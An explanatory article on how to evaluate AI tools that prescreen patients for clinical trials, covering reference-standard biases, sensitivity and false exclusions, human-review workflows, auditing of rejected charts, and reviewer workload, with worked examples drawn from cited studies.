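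Even experienced doctors with simple criteria miss eligible patients. Krückel, Fasching and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, had two specialists and two junior physicians screen 124 breast clinic patients in Erlangen, Germany, for six invented trials with five criteria each. Two patients fitted the first trial. One junior physician found both, and the other found neither. Five patients fitted the third trial, and no physician found more than three of them. Between them, however, the four physicians found 18 of the 19 patients who were eligible for any trial. (ChatGPT-4.0, an old model by now, did worse than the physicians.)

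In Krückel and colleagues' study, two experts set the standard in advance, then rechecked every case in which the AI or a physician had disagreed with it. Rechecking helps because the standard can be wrong. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, the AI found an outcome that the human reviewers had missed, which would be scored as an AI error without a recheck. But rechecking disagreements cannot catch a mistake that the experts, the physicians and the AI all made.

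Random mistakes in the reference standard don't favor assisted or unassisted staff, but they make the difference between them look smaller. If the standard is wrong on a random 5% of yes-or-no decisions, a true five-point gap in accuracy will appear as 4.5 points. The comparison becomes unfair when the standard tends to be wrong on the same decisions as one of the methods being compared.

### Nine patients against four in San Antonio

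Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, report one of the largest gaps between AI and manual screening. They adapted the first version of TrialGPT to run on a small language model inside UT Health San Antonio, and used it to look for candidates for a trial in Alzheimer's-related psychosis. It found 81.8% of the eligible patients, compared with 36.4% for manual screening.

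The AI read a year of progress notes for 149 patients of one specialist and gave each patient a score, with 2 or more counting as a match. Two reviewers independently judged every patient, and the trial's principal investigator settled their disagreements. By this standard, 11 patients were eligible. Syed and colleagues then had a trial screener judge 55 of the charts, chosen because the AI had scored them between 1 and 3.

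| | Eligible patients found | False inclusions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all 149 patients | 9 of 11 | 3 | 96.6% |
| Calling all 149 ineligible | 0 of 11 | 0 | 92.6% |
| AI, 55 selected charts | 9 of 11 | 3 | 90.9% |
| Manual screener, 55 selected charts | 4 of 11 | 1 | 85.5% |

The AI's accuracy on the full group was only four points higher than that of a rule that finds nobody eligible. Similarly, assisted and unassisted clinicians in the NCI experiment both agreed with the standard about 94% of the time, but answering "definitely ineligible" every time would have scored 80%.

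Sensitivity is the more informative measure here, but it is based on only 11 eligible patients. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 52% to 95% for the AI and from 15% to 65% for the screener. Since both judged the same patients, a paired test is fairer, using only the eligible patients whom one found and the other missed. Syed and colleagues don't report how many eligible patients both found. If the AI found all four of the screener's patients and five more, which is the result most favorable to it, the p-value would be 0.06. With less overlap, it could be as high as 0.18. The AI probably did find more of the eligible patients, but the study can't establish by how much.

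Selecting charts by the AI's score could have hidden the AI's worst mistakes, because an eligible patient with a score of 0.5 would have been left out of the comparison with the screener. But the reviewers judged all 149 patients, and all 11 eligible patients were among the 55 selected. The selection did make the screener's accuracy look worse, because it removed 94 ineligible patients, many of them presumably easy to reject. If the screener had rejected all 94, manual accuracy would have been 94.6%, two points below the AI's instead of more than five.

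The manual result also comes from one person. Even the strictest of Hilton and colleagues' 11 screeners accepted nine of the 14 eligible women, or 64%. The San Antonio screener's 36% may reflect harder charts or unusual caution.

Syed and colleagues write that manual review tended to exclude borderline cases. The standard is also least certain for these cases. If two of the patients whom the AI found and the screener rejected were really ineligible, the AI would have found seven of nine eligible patients (78%) and the screener four of nine (44%). The AI would also have made five false inclusions instead of three.

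The investigator who settled the reviewers' disagreements was also the doctor treating all 149 patients. This has an advantage, because the investigator makes the final eligibility decision in a trial, and a doctor who knows the patients may correct a misleading note. But the doctor may also have known facts that appear in no note. The AI and the screener would then have been marked wrong for missing information they could not have read.

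### From criteria to patients

Many studies score each criterion separately, which makes a system look more accurate than it is at deciding whether a patient can join. If an AI is right 97% of the time on each of 13 criteria, and its errors are independent, it has a 67% chance (0.97^13) of getting all 13 right for a given patient. With 49 criteria, the median for trials in 2016–2020, the chance is 22%.

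A single wrong answer has different effects on eligible and ineligible patients. Ruth is eligible, so the AI must get every criterion right to pass her, and it will reject a third of patients like her. To pass a patient who fails exactly one criterion, the AI must be wrong about that criterion and right about the other 12, which happens about 2% of the time. The same 97% accuracy per criterion therefore produces a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 98%, so nearly all the harm comes from false exclusions.

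Errors in real charts are not independent. A badly organized record can cause several at once, which leaves more of the other charts fully correct. The RECTIFIER figures allow a check on how much this matters:

| | Accuracy on the worst criterion | All 13 accuracies multiplied | Actual accuracy on overall eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECTIFIER | 97.9% | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Study staff | 91.7% | 87.0% | 89.1% |

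Multiplying gives only approximately the right answer for both, partly because the number of patients with answers varied by criterion in Unlu and colleagues' data. Reviews often quote RECTIFIER's range of 97.9% to 100%, as Aggarwal and Bhatt do. For a site that wants to know how often the software misjudges a patient, the relevant figure is 92.7%, which means the software is wrong about roughly one patient in 14.

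The result is more extreme in the Pennsylvania and Emory trial, which had 13 facts per chart. Coordinators using AI got 76.1% of the facts right, so if errors were independent, only about three charts in 100 would be entirely correct, compared with about one in 100 without AI. These are not rates of correct eligibility decisions, since a wrong fact does not always change whether a patient qualifies.

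Software can avoid some false exclusions by not requiring patients to meet every criterion. Morrison and colleagues note that strict matching often excludes patients who might still be eligible in practice. They cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which giving more weight to important criteria produced better matches. However, a looser rule also passes more ineligible patients and follows the protocol's literal requirements less closely.

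### When the tested judgments help set the standard

In the NCI experiment, Fang and colleagues needed a correct answer for each of 900 decisions. A clinician who had not seen the AI's output judged them all. The two clinicians in the experiment then gave their answers, one with the AI's help and one without. If all three answers matched, that answer became the standard; otherwise, a fourth clinician decided. The experiment was therefore testing two of the three answers used to set the standard.

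Statisticians call this incorporation bias. Suppose that the AI and every clinician are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors. Under this procedure, each tested clinician would score 89.4%, while the AI, which has no vote, would score 87.8%. The clinicians would score 1.6 points higher than an equally accurate AI because they helped to set the standard.

In the actual experiment, the clinicians were about five points ahead of the AI alone, so a bias of this size would explain only part of their lead. The bias matters less for the comparison between assisted and unassisted clinicians, because each condition supplied one answer per decision. The AI could still influence the standard through a clinician who followed it, but the first clinician's blinded answers limit this risk. A wrong answer from the AI could become the standard only if the other two clinicians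 made the same mistake or the fourth clinician accepted it.

### When nobody checks the rejected charts

Verification bias arises when researchers check only the patients whom the AI judged eligible. False exclusions then go undetected, so a system that misses half of the eligible patients can look excellent.

In Fang and colleagues' wider evaluation of TrialGPT 2.0, NIH investigators wrote 126 invented patients, each designed to fit one trial among 1,373. Clinicians then checked up to ten trials that the system had highly recommended for each patient, and in 95% of cases they found at least one worth recommending. But the trial that the patient was written to fit appeared in the system's top ten only 70% of the time. The 95% is a fair measure if the aim is to find a patient some suitable trial, but a coordinator who recruits for one trial needs to know how often the system would miss her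 patients, and the 70% is closer to measuring that. Fang and colleagues warn against reading figures like the 95% as a measure of how many suitable trials the system finds.

Running two searches side by side can reveal some of the eligible patients that one search misses. In *Use of Electronic Health Records*, a study team looked for participants with both a standard search of the hospital's records and automatic alerts. Both methods found 287 eligible patients, the alerts alone found another 30, and the standard search alone found another 12. If the team had used only the standard search, it would have found 299 eligible patients and not known about the other 30.

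The overlap also gives an estimate of how many patients both methods missed. If the methods missed patients independently, the number would be 30 × 12 / 287, or about one. The real number may well be higher, because two searches of the same hospital's records are likely to miss the same kinds of patients.

PANCR-AI avoided both biases. The oncologists who set its standard were not treating the patients, and the AI's answers had no part in the standard. The oncologists also judged every pairing, including those the AI rejected, so the false exclusions can be counted. All three language models had a specificity of about 92%, but their sensitivity ranged from 83.3% to 92.2%, so each wrongly rejected between 14 and 30 of the 180 eligible pairings.

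The study achieved this by using a narrow definition of eligibility. It dropped criteria that the tumor board reports did not cover, such as life expectancy, which left only six inclusion criteria (35% of the total) for one trial. When a patient's report lacked the information needed to judge a remaining criterion, the study counted that criterion as met, so Ruth's missing brain MRI would not have excluded her. Software that rejects patients whenever information is missing would score badly under this rule, but it would score well if missing information counted as a failure to meet the criterion. Like the earlier RECTIFIER comparison, the study tested the AI without staff using its answers.

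### What the pooled figures measure

*Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 studies and combines the results of those that reported comparable figures. For tools that screen patients, it estimates a sensitivity of 91% (95% confidence interval about 84% to 95%) and a specificity of 74% (33% to 94%). Across that specificity range, the tools would wrongly include between 60 and 670 of every 1,000 ineligible patients.

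The pooled accuracy is 95%, which is higher than both the pooled sensitivity and the pooled specificity. A single set of patients couldn't produce this result, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of eligible and ineligible patients. The three estimates must come from different groups of studies, as most studies reported only some of the measures. Differences between studies also account for more than 90% of the variation in results, and Yin and colleagues found signs that studies with good results were more likely to be published. They advise reading the averages as descriptions of a varied set of studies. A hospital can't use them to predict how a particular tool will perform.

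The meta-analysis shows that many AI tools find most of the patients that manual review found. It cannot show that they find eligible patients the review missed, because manual review or a similar clinical judgment usually defined the correct answer. By that standard, a tool scores perfectly only if it agrees completely with the staff, and an eligible patient whom only the AI noticed counts as a false inclusion.

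The pooled figures also measure the tools alone, so they cannot show whether staff screen more accurately with AI assistance. The search for studies ended in June 2024, too early to include the randomized RECTIFIER trial, the final Pennsylvania and Emory results and the NCI experiment with TrialGPT 2.0.

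## Which charts a person still reads

Two sites can use the same software and equally skilled staff and still make different mistakes, because a coordinator can correct errors only in the charts she opens. Suppose a site has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are eligible for a trial. The AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. A coordinator who reads charts without it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. When she reads only the charts that the AI has passed, with its evidence in front of her, both of her rates are 95%. If all errors are independent, the average results are:

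| Arrangement | Charts a person reads | Eligible patients found | False exclusions | False inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator alone | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| AI alone | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Coordinator reads only AI-passed charts | 180 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Both search, and either one's find counts | 1,000 | 98 | 2 | 130.5 |
| Both search, and she rechecks the AI's extra candidates | 1,103.5 | 97.1 | 2.9 | 49.3 |

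### Reading only the charts the AI passes

The AI passes 180 charts, half of them for ineligible patients. The coordinator reads these charts, rejects nearly all the ineligible patients and keeps 95% of the 90 eligible ones. The final sensitivity is therefore 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. It couldn't exceed the AI's 90% even if she made no mistakes, because ten eligible patients are among the 820 charts she never opens. Still, the site finds more eligible patients than it would by hand, with a tenth of the false inclusions and less than a fifth of the reading. The randomized RECTIFIER trial used this arrangement.

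The gain in sensitivity assumes that the coordinator improves from 80% to 95%. This is plausible, since the AI shows her where the evidence is and she has far fewer charts to read. If she still recognized only 80% of the eligible patients among those charts, the final sensitivity would be 72%, which is worse than manual screening. She has to reach 89% (0.80 / 0.90) to match manual screening.

The reviewer sees only charts the AI has judged eligible overall, so automation bias (following the AI too readily) can add false inclusions but not false exclusions. If she caught only 70% of the charts the AI wrongly passed, 27 would remain, still fewer than the 45 from manual screening.

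Having the AI pass more charts lets a site find more eligible patients. Patel and colleagues tested TRIAGE, a system that scores patients for cancer trials, on 827 patients and compared it with expert coordinators. At the study's threshold of 0.40, sensitivity was 78.3% and specificity 98.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raised sensitivity to 98.7% and reduced specificity only to 97.6%. At 0.62, the system included no ineligible patients but missed about 60% of the eligible ones. The best threshold may differ for another trial, so a site would need to check it on its own charts.

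In San Antonio, both eligible patients the AI missed had scored about 1.7, just below the cutoff of 2. Syed and colleagues suggest that a small change to the cutoff could catch such cases. A person who read every chart that scored at least 1 would have seen all 11 eligible patients, but would have had to read 55 charts instead of 12.

Lowering the threshold does not help when the filter's data contain no sign that a patient might fit. *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* describes a filter that used a simple database query. Staff read the 123 charts it selected and found 18 eligible patients. Clinicians noticed three more during routine care. The query missed eligible patients because the coded data were incomplete. It found 86% of the *known* eligible patients, but that figure would have been 100% if clinicians had not noticed the other three.

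### Counting either searcher's finds

When the coordinator and the AI search separately and the site accepts patients found by either, it loses only the eligible patients that both miss. If their errors are independent, that is 10% of 20%, or two eligible patients in 100, which gives a sensitivity of 98%.

This figure falls quickly if the AI and the coordinator miss the same patients. The AI misses ten eligible patients and the coordinator misses 20. If five of the AI's ten are also among her 20, sensitivity is 95%. If all ten are, it is 90%, and reading 1,000 charts has let her add no eligible patients to the AI's list. A missing page or a badly scanned letter could easily cause both to miss the same patient.

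Some evidence on overlap comes from a similar task, picking out relevant papers for a literature review. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of decisions, two made by people and seven by language models. Seven of the 316 relevant papers were selected in only one set, and each time that set was a person's. Adding a person to a group of models may therefore help more than adding another model. But the 316 exclude any relevant paper that all of the original screeners rejected, so the count can't show whether they all tend to miss the same kinds of paper.

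The drawback of the parallel search is that it produces extra candidates to check. In the example, the AI proposes 103.5 patients whom the coordinator did not select, 18 of them eligible. She has to read about six charts for each additional eligible patient, fewer than the 12.5 per patient in her own search. If the site skips this check, it ends up with 130.5 false inclusions, nearly three times as many as from manual screening.

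The tumor board in Illinois worked this way. Of its 54 final recommendations, 37 came only from the AI, nine only from the clinical reviewers and eight from both. The AI had proposed 339 trials, so the board considered about nine AI proposals for every recommendation that the reviewers had missed. According to Fang and colleagues, clinicians judged the patient ineligible for only 12 of the 339 trials. For another 282, they judged that the patient was eligible but had no good reason to join.

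For three patients, only the reviewers' list contained trials that the board recommended. In each case the AI had applied the criteria literally. It excluded one patient from a trial of first treatments because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians recognized that doctors had given it after mistaking the lung tumor for the spread of another cancer, so the lung tumor itself was effectively untreated. The AI was less clearly wrong in another case, where the protocol allowed no treatment between progression on a certain drug and the trial, and the patient had received one. The board kept the trial as an option to discuss, but formal screening might well have ruled the patient out.

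### Letting the AI settle the clear cases

MSK-MATCH, the system at Memorial Sloan Kettering, refers the harder cases to a person. In its retrospective test, the AI settled 61.9% of cases alone, and the whole workflow was 98.6% accurate. Even if every error had been in the cases the AI settled alone, it would have been wrong about only 2.3% of them, so the sorting worked well on these records. A prospective study, planned to start in January 2026, is meant to test the workflow on new patients.

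Rosenthal and colleagues report that reviewing a referred case took 43 seconds with the AI's explanations, compared with 20 minutes without them. The average cost was $0.96 per patient and trial. The records contained 88,518 documents, or about 121 per patient. Nobody can read 121 documents in 43 seconds, so the reviewer must have judged each case mostly from the AI's explanation and the passages it cited, without searching the chart again.

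Such a division depends on how the software distinguishes clear cases from unclear ones. The easiest method is to ask the language model how confident it is. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), another study of literature screening, found that stated confidence did not reliably indicate a correct decision. Models that found nearly all the relevant papers often gave some of the least accurate confidence figures. Having a second model criticize the first one's answer made these figures more accurate.

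Another method is to give the model an "uncertain" category and have a person review whatever it puts there. In the NCI experiment, TrialGPT 2.0 had a middle category, "possible match". If the institute had let the model settle every other case, a person would have seen 83 of the 900 patient–trial pairs, by Fang and colleagues' counts. The model would have been wrong about 43 of the other 817, and in 11 of those it would have confused a good match with a clear mismatch. It recognized only 27 of the 59 pairs that the reference standard classed as uncertain.

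The main danger of this arrangement is a wrong but definite answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that such an answer doesn't alert a physician to check it. The two models in that study that agreed best with physicians never used the option to abstain. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work showing that abstention can harm patients with less common conditions even when a model's confidence looks accurate on average.

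The AI was confidently wrong about Ruth's maintenance chemotherapy. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Kentucky prototype, tried on synthetic records, that directs reviewers to confident matches and ambiguous cases. A confident "not eligible" falls into neither group, so nobody would open Ruth's chart.

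### Learning which verdicts to distrust

A site can instead base its confidence on how often clinicians have overturned similar verdicts. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, developed such a method at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb for the very question that the AI got wrong about Ruth, whether a change of treatment starts a new line. They estimate the probability *p* that a verdict is wrong as:

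*p* = (*e* + 4*π*) / (*n* + 4)

Here *n* is the number of similar verdicts that clinicians have checked, and *e* is the number they overturned. The starting estimate, *π*, comes from how clinicians usually decide that type of treatment change. It counts as much as four checked verdicts, so it matters less as *n* grows.

Suppose clinicians have reviewed ten patients who went from chemotherapy to maintenance with one of the same drugs, and counted a new line for only one of them. The method then starts with an 83% chance that a verdict of "new line" is wrong. If the AI gave that verdict for two of the ten and clinicians overturned both, *p* is (2 + 4 × 0.83) / (2 + 4), or 89%. Ruth's chart would go near the top of the review pile, however confident the AI was.

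Oni and colleagues simulated the method on 136 patients with myeloma whose lines of treatment clinicians had already determined. The language model was wrong about 56 of 780 treatment changes, and the errors clustered. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but only 5% of the errors. Changes involving a stem cell transplant made up 9% of the changes and 34% of the errors, because the answer depended on whether doctors had planned the transplant or resorted to it after a relapse, and records often didn't state this. The simulation then measured how many patients clinicians had to review before those with an uncorrected error fell to 5% of the group:

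| Patients reviewed first | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Those with an actual error (impossible in practice) | 29.8% |
| Those with the least support from clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
| Those with the lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% |
| A random selection | 81.9% |

The model's own confidence was better than chance for choosing which charts a person should read, but clinicians' past decisions were a much better guide. Even with that guide, clinicians had to review nearly half of the patients to settle a single question, and a trial may have dozens of criteria. A site starting a new kind of trial would also have few past decisions to learn from.

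### Asking for the missing fact

Some cases are unclear because the chart lacks a fact, so rereading it will not help. Kern cites earlier studies in which 20% to 25% of prescreened patients could not be classified for lack of clear data. His prototype, TrialTriage, requests those data from the investigator by email.

Kern tested it on 90 invented patients with pancreatic cancer, described in two or three sentences each by three language models. The system classified all 90 correctly, including the 30 ambiguous ones. This is weak evidence about real charts, because the models wrote the cases from the same seven criteria that the system's fixed rules apply. On the first run with one model's cases, more than half of the verdicts disagreed with the answer key. The rules recognized "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern got the perfect score after correcting them. Real notes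 contain many more such variants, and a hospital has no answer key to show which ones the rules miss.

The email exchange had an even smaller test, in which Kern played the investigator for six ambiguous cases and answered within a day. Four patients became eligible, and two stayed ambiguous because he replied that he did not have the information. Busy investigators may need most of the 48 hours the system allows. Kern cites a study in which 20% of patients started another treatment within 48 hours of a scan that showed their cancer growing.

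Five experienced clinicians also classified 30 of the cases and made five errors in 150 decisions. Two of them judged the same 83-year-old eligible, although the trial's age limit was 80. A second human reader may not catch that kind of error, which a fixed rule would prevent.

### Whether to remove the person altogether

When a coordinator reads only the charts that the AI passes, the AI alone rules out about 820 of the 1,000 patients in the example, so the dispute over human review concerns the other 180.

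In an August 2026 *JAMA* article, Emanuel and colleagues made a general case for letting AI work alone. (An excerpt appears on *Societal Innovation*, a page from Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.) They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks, such as diagnosis and choosing tests, and that the gap will probably widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills by relying on it. Their central claim is that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. In screening, for example, a coordinator who is usually wrong when she disagrees with the AI lowers accuracy by overruling it.

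*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat people who use the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but argues that these tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which calls for AI "teammates" instead of AI doctors, makes a similar point about the gap between test results and real deployments.

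The evidence from screening and diagnosis is mixed on whether the claim's condition holds. In Everett and colleagues' diagnostic trial, the AI alone scored 87% and the physicians who used it scored 82% or 85%, as Emanuel and colleagues would predict. In the NCI experiment, the AI alone agreed with the reference standard on 89.0% of decisions and the assisted clinicians agreed on 94.0%, so removing the clinicians would have led to more errors.

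Even where the AI alone is more sensitive than the AI and a person combined, a site may want the person to remove false inclusions. In the example, the coordinator's review of the 180 charts loses 4.5 eligible patients and removes 85.5 false inclusions. Dropping the review makes sense only if losing an eligible patient is more than 19 times as bad as a false inclusion, or if the staff time would be better used elsewhere. Some sites might drop it because formal screening would still catch most of the false inclusions, but they would then have dozens of unnecessary consent conversations and tests.

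Responsibility is a further obstacle. According to Epocrates's summary, the *JAMA* article predicts autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030, although regulation and liability are still based on human supervision. In a clinical trial, the investigator would remain responsible for the final eligibility decision even if no person took part in prescreening. But the investigator never sees the patients whom the AI rejects, so human oversight is weakest for those rejections, where mistakes are also hardest to discover. A site can address this without having a person read every chart.

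### Auditing the rejected charts

Lawyers have the same problem when software sorts the documents in a lawsuit and nobody reads the ones it discards. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a guide to document review software, defines the elusion rate as the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In the screening example, ten of the 820 rejected patients are eligible, an elusion rate of 1.2%. The site doesn't know this rate but can estimate it by having someone read a random sample of the rejected charts.

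Suppose the auditor reads 300 of the 820 and finds four eligible patients. Scaling up gives 4 × 820 / 300, or about 11 missed patients among all 820. The AI also passed 90 eligible patients, so its estimated sensitivity is 90 / (90 + 11), or 89%. When an audit finds no eligible patients, a rule of thumb, the rule of three, puts the upper 95% limit for the elusion rate at 3 divided by the sample size.

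| Charts audited | Eligible patients found | Missed patients among the 820 | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Up to about 25 | At least 78% |
| 300 | 0 | Up to about 8 | At least 92% |
| 300 | 4 | About 11 (95% interval 5 to 24) | About 89% (79% to 95%) |

A small audit that finds no eligible patients is therefore only weak evidence that the pile contains none. If the pile contained ten, an audit of 100 charts would miss all of them about 27% of the time.

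Real audits have the same limits. For a literature review, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) checked 207 papers that a model had rejected and found one that it should have kept. That projected to about nine missed papers among the 1,860 left unchecked, with a 95% interval from 0 to 50. ACEDS's *there is no one size fits all sample size*, written for specialists in legal document review, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The software's sensitivity could still be anywhere from 83% to 99%.

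An audit's precision depends mainly on how many charts the auditor reads and much less on how many rejections there are. Auditing 300 charts is a heavy burden for a site with only 820 rejections, but a hospital that uses the same software for many similar trials could draw those 300 from thousands. It can also sample a larger share of the rejections that are more likely to be wrong. For another literature review, *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) sampled 90 of a model's high-confidence rejections and, at a higher rate, 60 of its medium-confidence ones. Nine of the 60 needed another look, while the team accepted the remaining high-confidence rejections without further review. A hospital could similarly sample more heavily among homeless patients or those with rare conditions, but it should still check some of the confident rejections, since Ruth's would be one of them.

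The ACEDS example assumes that reviewers judge the sample perfectly, but an auditor's mistakes can greatly inflate the estimate of how many patients the AI missed. If the unaided coordinator from the example audits 300 rejected charts, she finds about three of the three or four eligible patients, but at 95% specificity she also wrongly flags about 15 ineligible ones. An estimate based on all 18 flags would be nearly 50 missed patients instead of ten. If a second expert checks the flags and removes the wrong ones, the estimate falls to about eight, which is slightly too low because nobody has rechecked the charts in which she overlooked an eligible patient.

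## Where the reviewers' time goes

If a coordinator needs half an hour per chart, auditing 300 rejected charts takes 150 hours. In the example with 1,000 patients, she saves 410 hours by reading only the 180 charts that the AI passes, so the audit uses more than a third of the saving. Audits are part of the review burden, which is all the human work that a screening system leaves or creates. Timing studies have usually measured only part of it, such as reading a chart or deciding on a trial.

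### Why a faster step can leave the day unchanged

When a tool finds facts in a chart, reviewers check those facts instead of searching for them. In the Pennsylvania and Emory trial, the checking seems to have taken about as long as the searching it replaced, since coordinators needed about 37 minutes per chart with or without the tool.

Even when checking is quicker, a coordinator may use the time saved to screen more patients, and every patient she passes creates more work. Ruth's coordinator reads 40 charts a week at 30 minutes each, or 20 hours. Suppose she passes one chart in six, and each of those patients takes another 45 minutes for a message to the oncologist, a phone call and an entry in the screening log. She then spends 25 hours a week on screening. If AI cuts the reading to 20 minutes per chart and she still reads for 20 hours, she gets through 60 charts, passes ten patients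 and works 27.5 hours. To stay within 25 hours, she has to stop at about 54 charts, so she screens about 35% more patients instead of 50% more.

### Charts per true candidate

How much of this work is wasted depends on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients judged eligible who truly are. If a coordinator reviews every chart that the AI passes, then:

Charts reviewed per true candidate = 1 / PPV

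At a PPV of 50%, the reviewer reads two charts for each true candidate, and at 10% she reads ten. Her time per true candidate is the number of charts multiplied by the minutes per chart. A tool with a PPV of 10% and five-minute reviews therefore takes 50 minutes of her time per true candidate, compared with 40 minutes for a tool with a PPV of 50% and 20-minute reviews.

The same rule applies without AI, except that the share of eligible patients in the pile replaces PPV. If one patient in ten is eligible, she reads ten charts per true candidate. Any filter that selects better than chance lowers that number for the same pile, but AI also lets a site search a much larger pile. Suppose she used to read the 200 charts of one oncologist's clinic, where 20 patients were eligible. Software with 90% sensitivity and specificity now searches 5,000 patients across the hospital, of whom 50 are eligible.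 It flags 45 of them and 495 ineligible patients, so she reviews 540 charts instead of 200, and 12 per true candidate instead of ten. The site finds more than twice as many eligible patients, which may well be worth the extra work. A vendor could also report that she didn't have to read the other 4,460 charts, but she would never have opened most of those without the software.

The result also depends on what counts as a true candidate. The Illinois tumor board reviewed just over one of TrialGPT 2.0's proposals for every trial the patient was eligible for, but 7.5 for every trial the board recommended.

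### The nurse navigator at Dana-Farber

*Identifying Oncology Clinical Trial Candidates Using Artificial Intelligence Predictions of Treatment Change* (2024) describes a nine-month pilot at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and reports the number of patients at every step. The institute's MatchMiner software matches patients to trials by the genetics of their tumors, but most matched patients do not need a new treatment at that moment. In the pilot, neural networks read radiology reports and predicted which patients were likely to start a new drug treatment. A nurse navigator who coordinated recruitment for nine early-phase trials received a weekly list of the flagged patients, reviewed it and contacted the oncologists of those who looked suitable.

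| Stage | Patients | Flagged patients per patient at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic match to a trial | 2,150 | |
| Flagged as likely to change treatment | 525 | 1 |
| Oncologist contacted | 74 | 7.1 |
| Consultation about a trial | 10 | 52.5 |
| Enrolled | 5 | 105 |

(A summary of a later talk, Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence-Detected Cancer Progression* (2025), gives six enrollments, but the published paper gives five.)

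The nurse therefore reviewed about seven patients for each call to an oncologist and 105 for each enrollment. At ten minutes per patient, each enrollment would take 17.5 hours of review. Screening also took the oncologists' time, since the nurse contacted them regarding 15 patients for each one who enrolled.

The slides for that talk label the 451 patients whom the nurse did not pass on as "ineligible", but *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Kehl) reports that ineligibility accounted for only 12% of the cases in which the nurse did not contact the oncologist. In 21% the patient had already decided to continue the current treatment, and in 14% the trial had no open places.

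If those percentages apply to the 451 patients, about 54 were ineligible and about 63 matched a trial that was full. Software that never flagged an ineligible patient would have reduced the reviews per contact from 7.1 to 6.4. An up-to-date list of open trial places would have reduced them to 6.2, without any improvement in the AI's reading.

The paper reports that the model cut the nurse's review by 95%, from 60,199 patient–trial matches to 3,168, or from roughly 1,500 a week to 80. This assumes that without the model a nurse would review every genomic match every week, and Kehl's chart of the review volume marks part of it as hypothetical. An earlier paper on the platform, *MatchMiner*, reports that for some of the institute's trials, staff first narrowed the matches by other requirements, such as an upcoming appointment, and then read the remaining patients' scan reports for signs that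 the cancer had grown. Because this left fewer matches to review, the real saving was probably well below 95%.

### What staff check and what they skip

Coordinators rarely read a chart from beginning to end. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Study Matching* (Goodwin, 2025) reports focus groups with eight coordinators at the Medical University of South Carolina, who saw a demonstration of a prototype screening tool. They said they first check "gatekeeper" criteria, the ones that most often rule patients out, and check the rest only for patients who pass. They also look for patients in likely places, such as the clinic list of a doctor who treats the disease or a ward where such patients usually stay.

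These habits limit how much time AI can save. A coordinator who can reject a patient in one minute on a gatekeeper criterion gains little from software that judges all 49 criteria, and she may lose time if she has to search a long list for the result on that criterion. Goodwin suggests that a tool could put patients who have passed the gatekeeper criteria at the top of its list. The coordinators wanted to be able to change which criteria a tool prioritizes after it is introduced, because teams sometimes learn which criteria are gatekeepers only once screening has begun, and the gatekeepers can differ between sites.

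*The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some* (La Rosa, Vaterkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 people involved in cancer trials, in which French staff described a similar two-step process. Clinicians first check a few facts, such as the stage of the cancer, previous treatment and the patient's general condition. A research assistant then compares the full record with all the criteria, which one oncologist said generally number about 60. The interviewees agreed that software should help with the first step and that people should keep doing the second. Staff would then still have to do the full review, which participants called time-consuming, and they would have more of it to do if the software sent them more patients.

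Staff get some of the information they need from patients and caregivers. In *Clinical researchers' insights on key data for eligibility screening in clinical studies*, a Columbia University survey aimed at 150 research professionals, Idnay, Gordon and colleagues (2024) asked what respondents look for in medical records and what they ask patients and caregivers. Software that reads charts may identify questions for a coordinator to ask, but she still has to ask them.

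Columbia's Criteria2Query 2.0 turns a trial's written criteria into a database search and shows users the medical concepts it has recognized so that they can correct them. Fang, Idnay and colleagues (2022), in *Combining human and machine intelligence for clinical trial eligibility querying*, had ten coordinators try it on Alzheimer's trials. The software recognized about 20 to 35 items in each trial. The coordinators made an average of 9.9 changes per trial, and more than half of these (5.35) were deletions. One coordinator removed "caregiver", which the database could not search for, and "under standard treatment", which was too broad. Experienced staff made more changes than novices.

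Deleting a criterion makes the search possible, but the criterion is still in the protocol, so someone has to check it by hand for every patient the looser search returns. This extra chart review can offset the time the software saves at the start of screening.

The ten coordinators rated the system 3.84 out of 5 for usability, below the 4.3 that counts as high on that scale, and 4.54 for ease of learning. The researchers excluded seven other evaluators who did not complete the tasks. If some of them gave up because the software frustrated them, the scores are too high.

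### What reviewers thought of TrialGPT 2.0

In a questionnaire by Fang and colleagues, thirteen clinical reviewers who had used TrialGPT 2.0 or reviewed its output rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that the system reduced the time required for trial review had the lowest average, 3.85. The statement that it increased their confidence in their screening decisions averaged 3.92, and overall satisfaction averaged 4.54.

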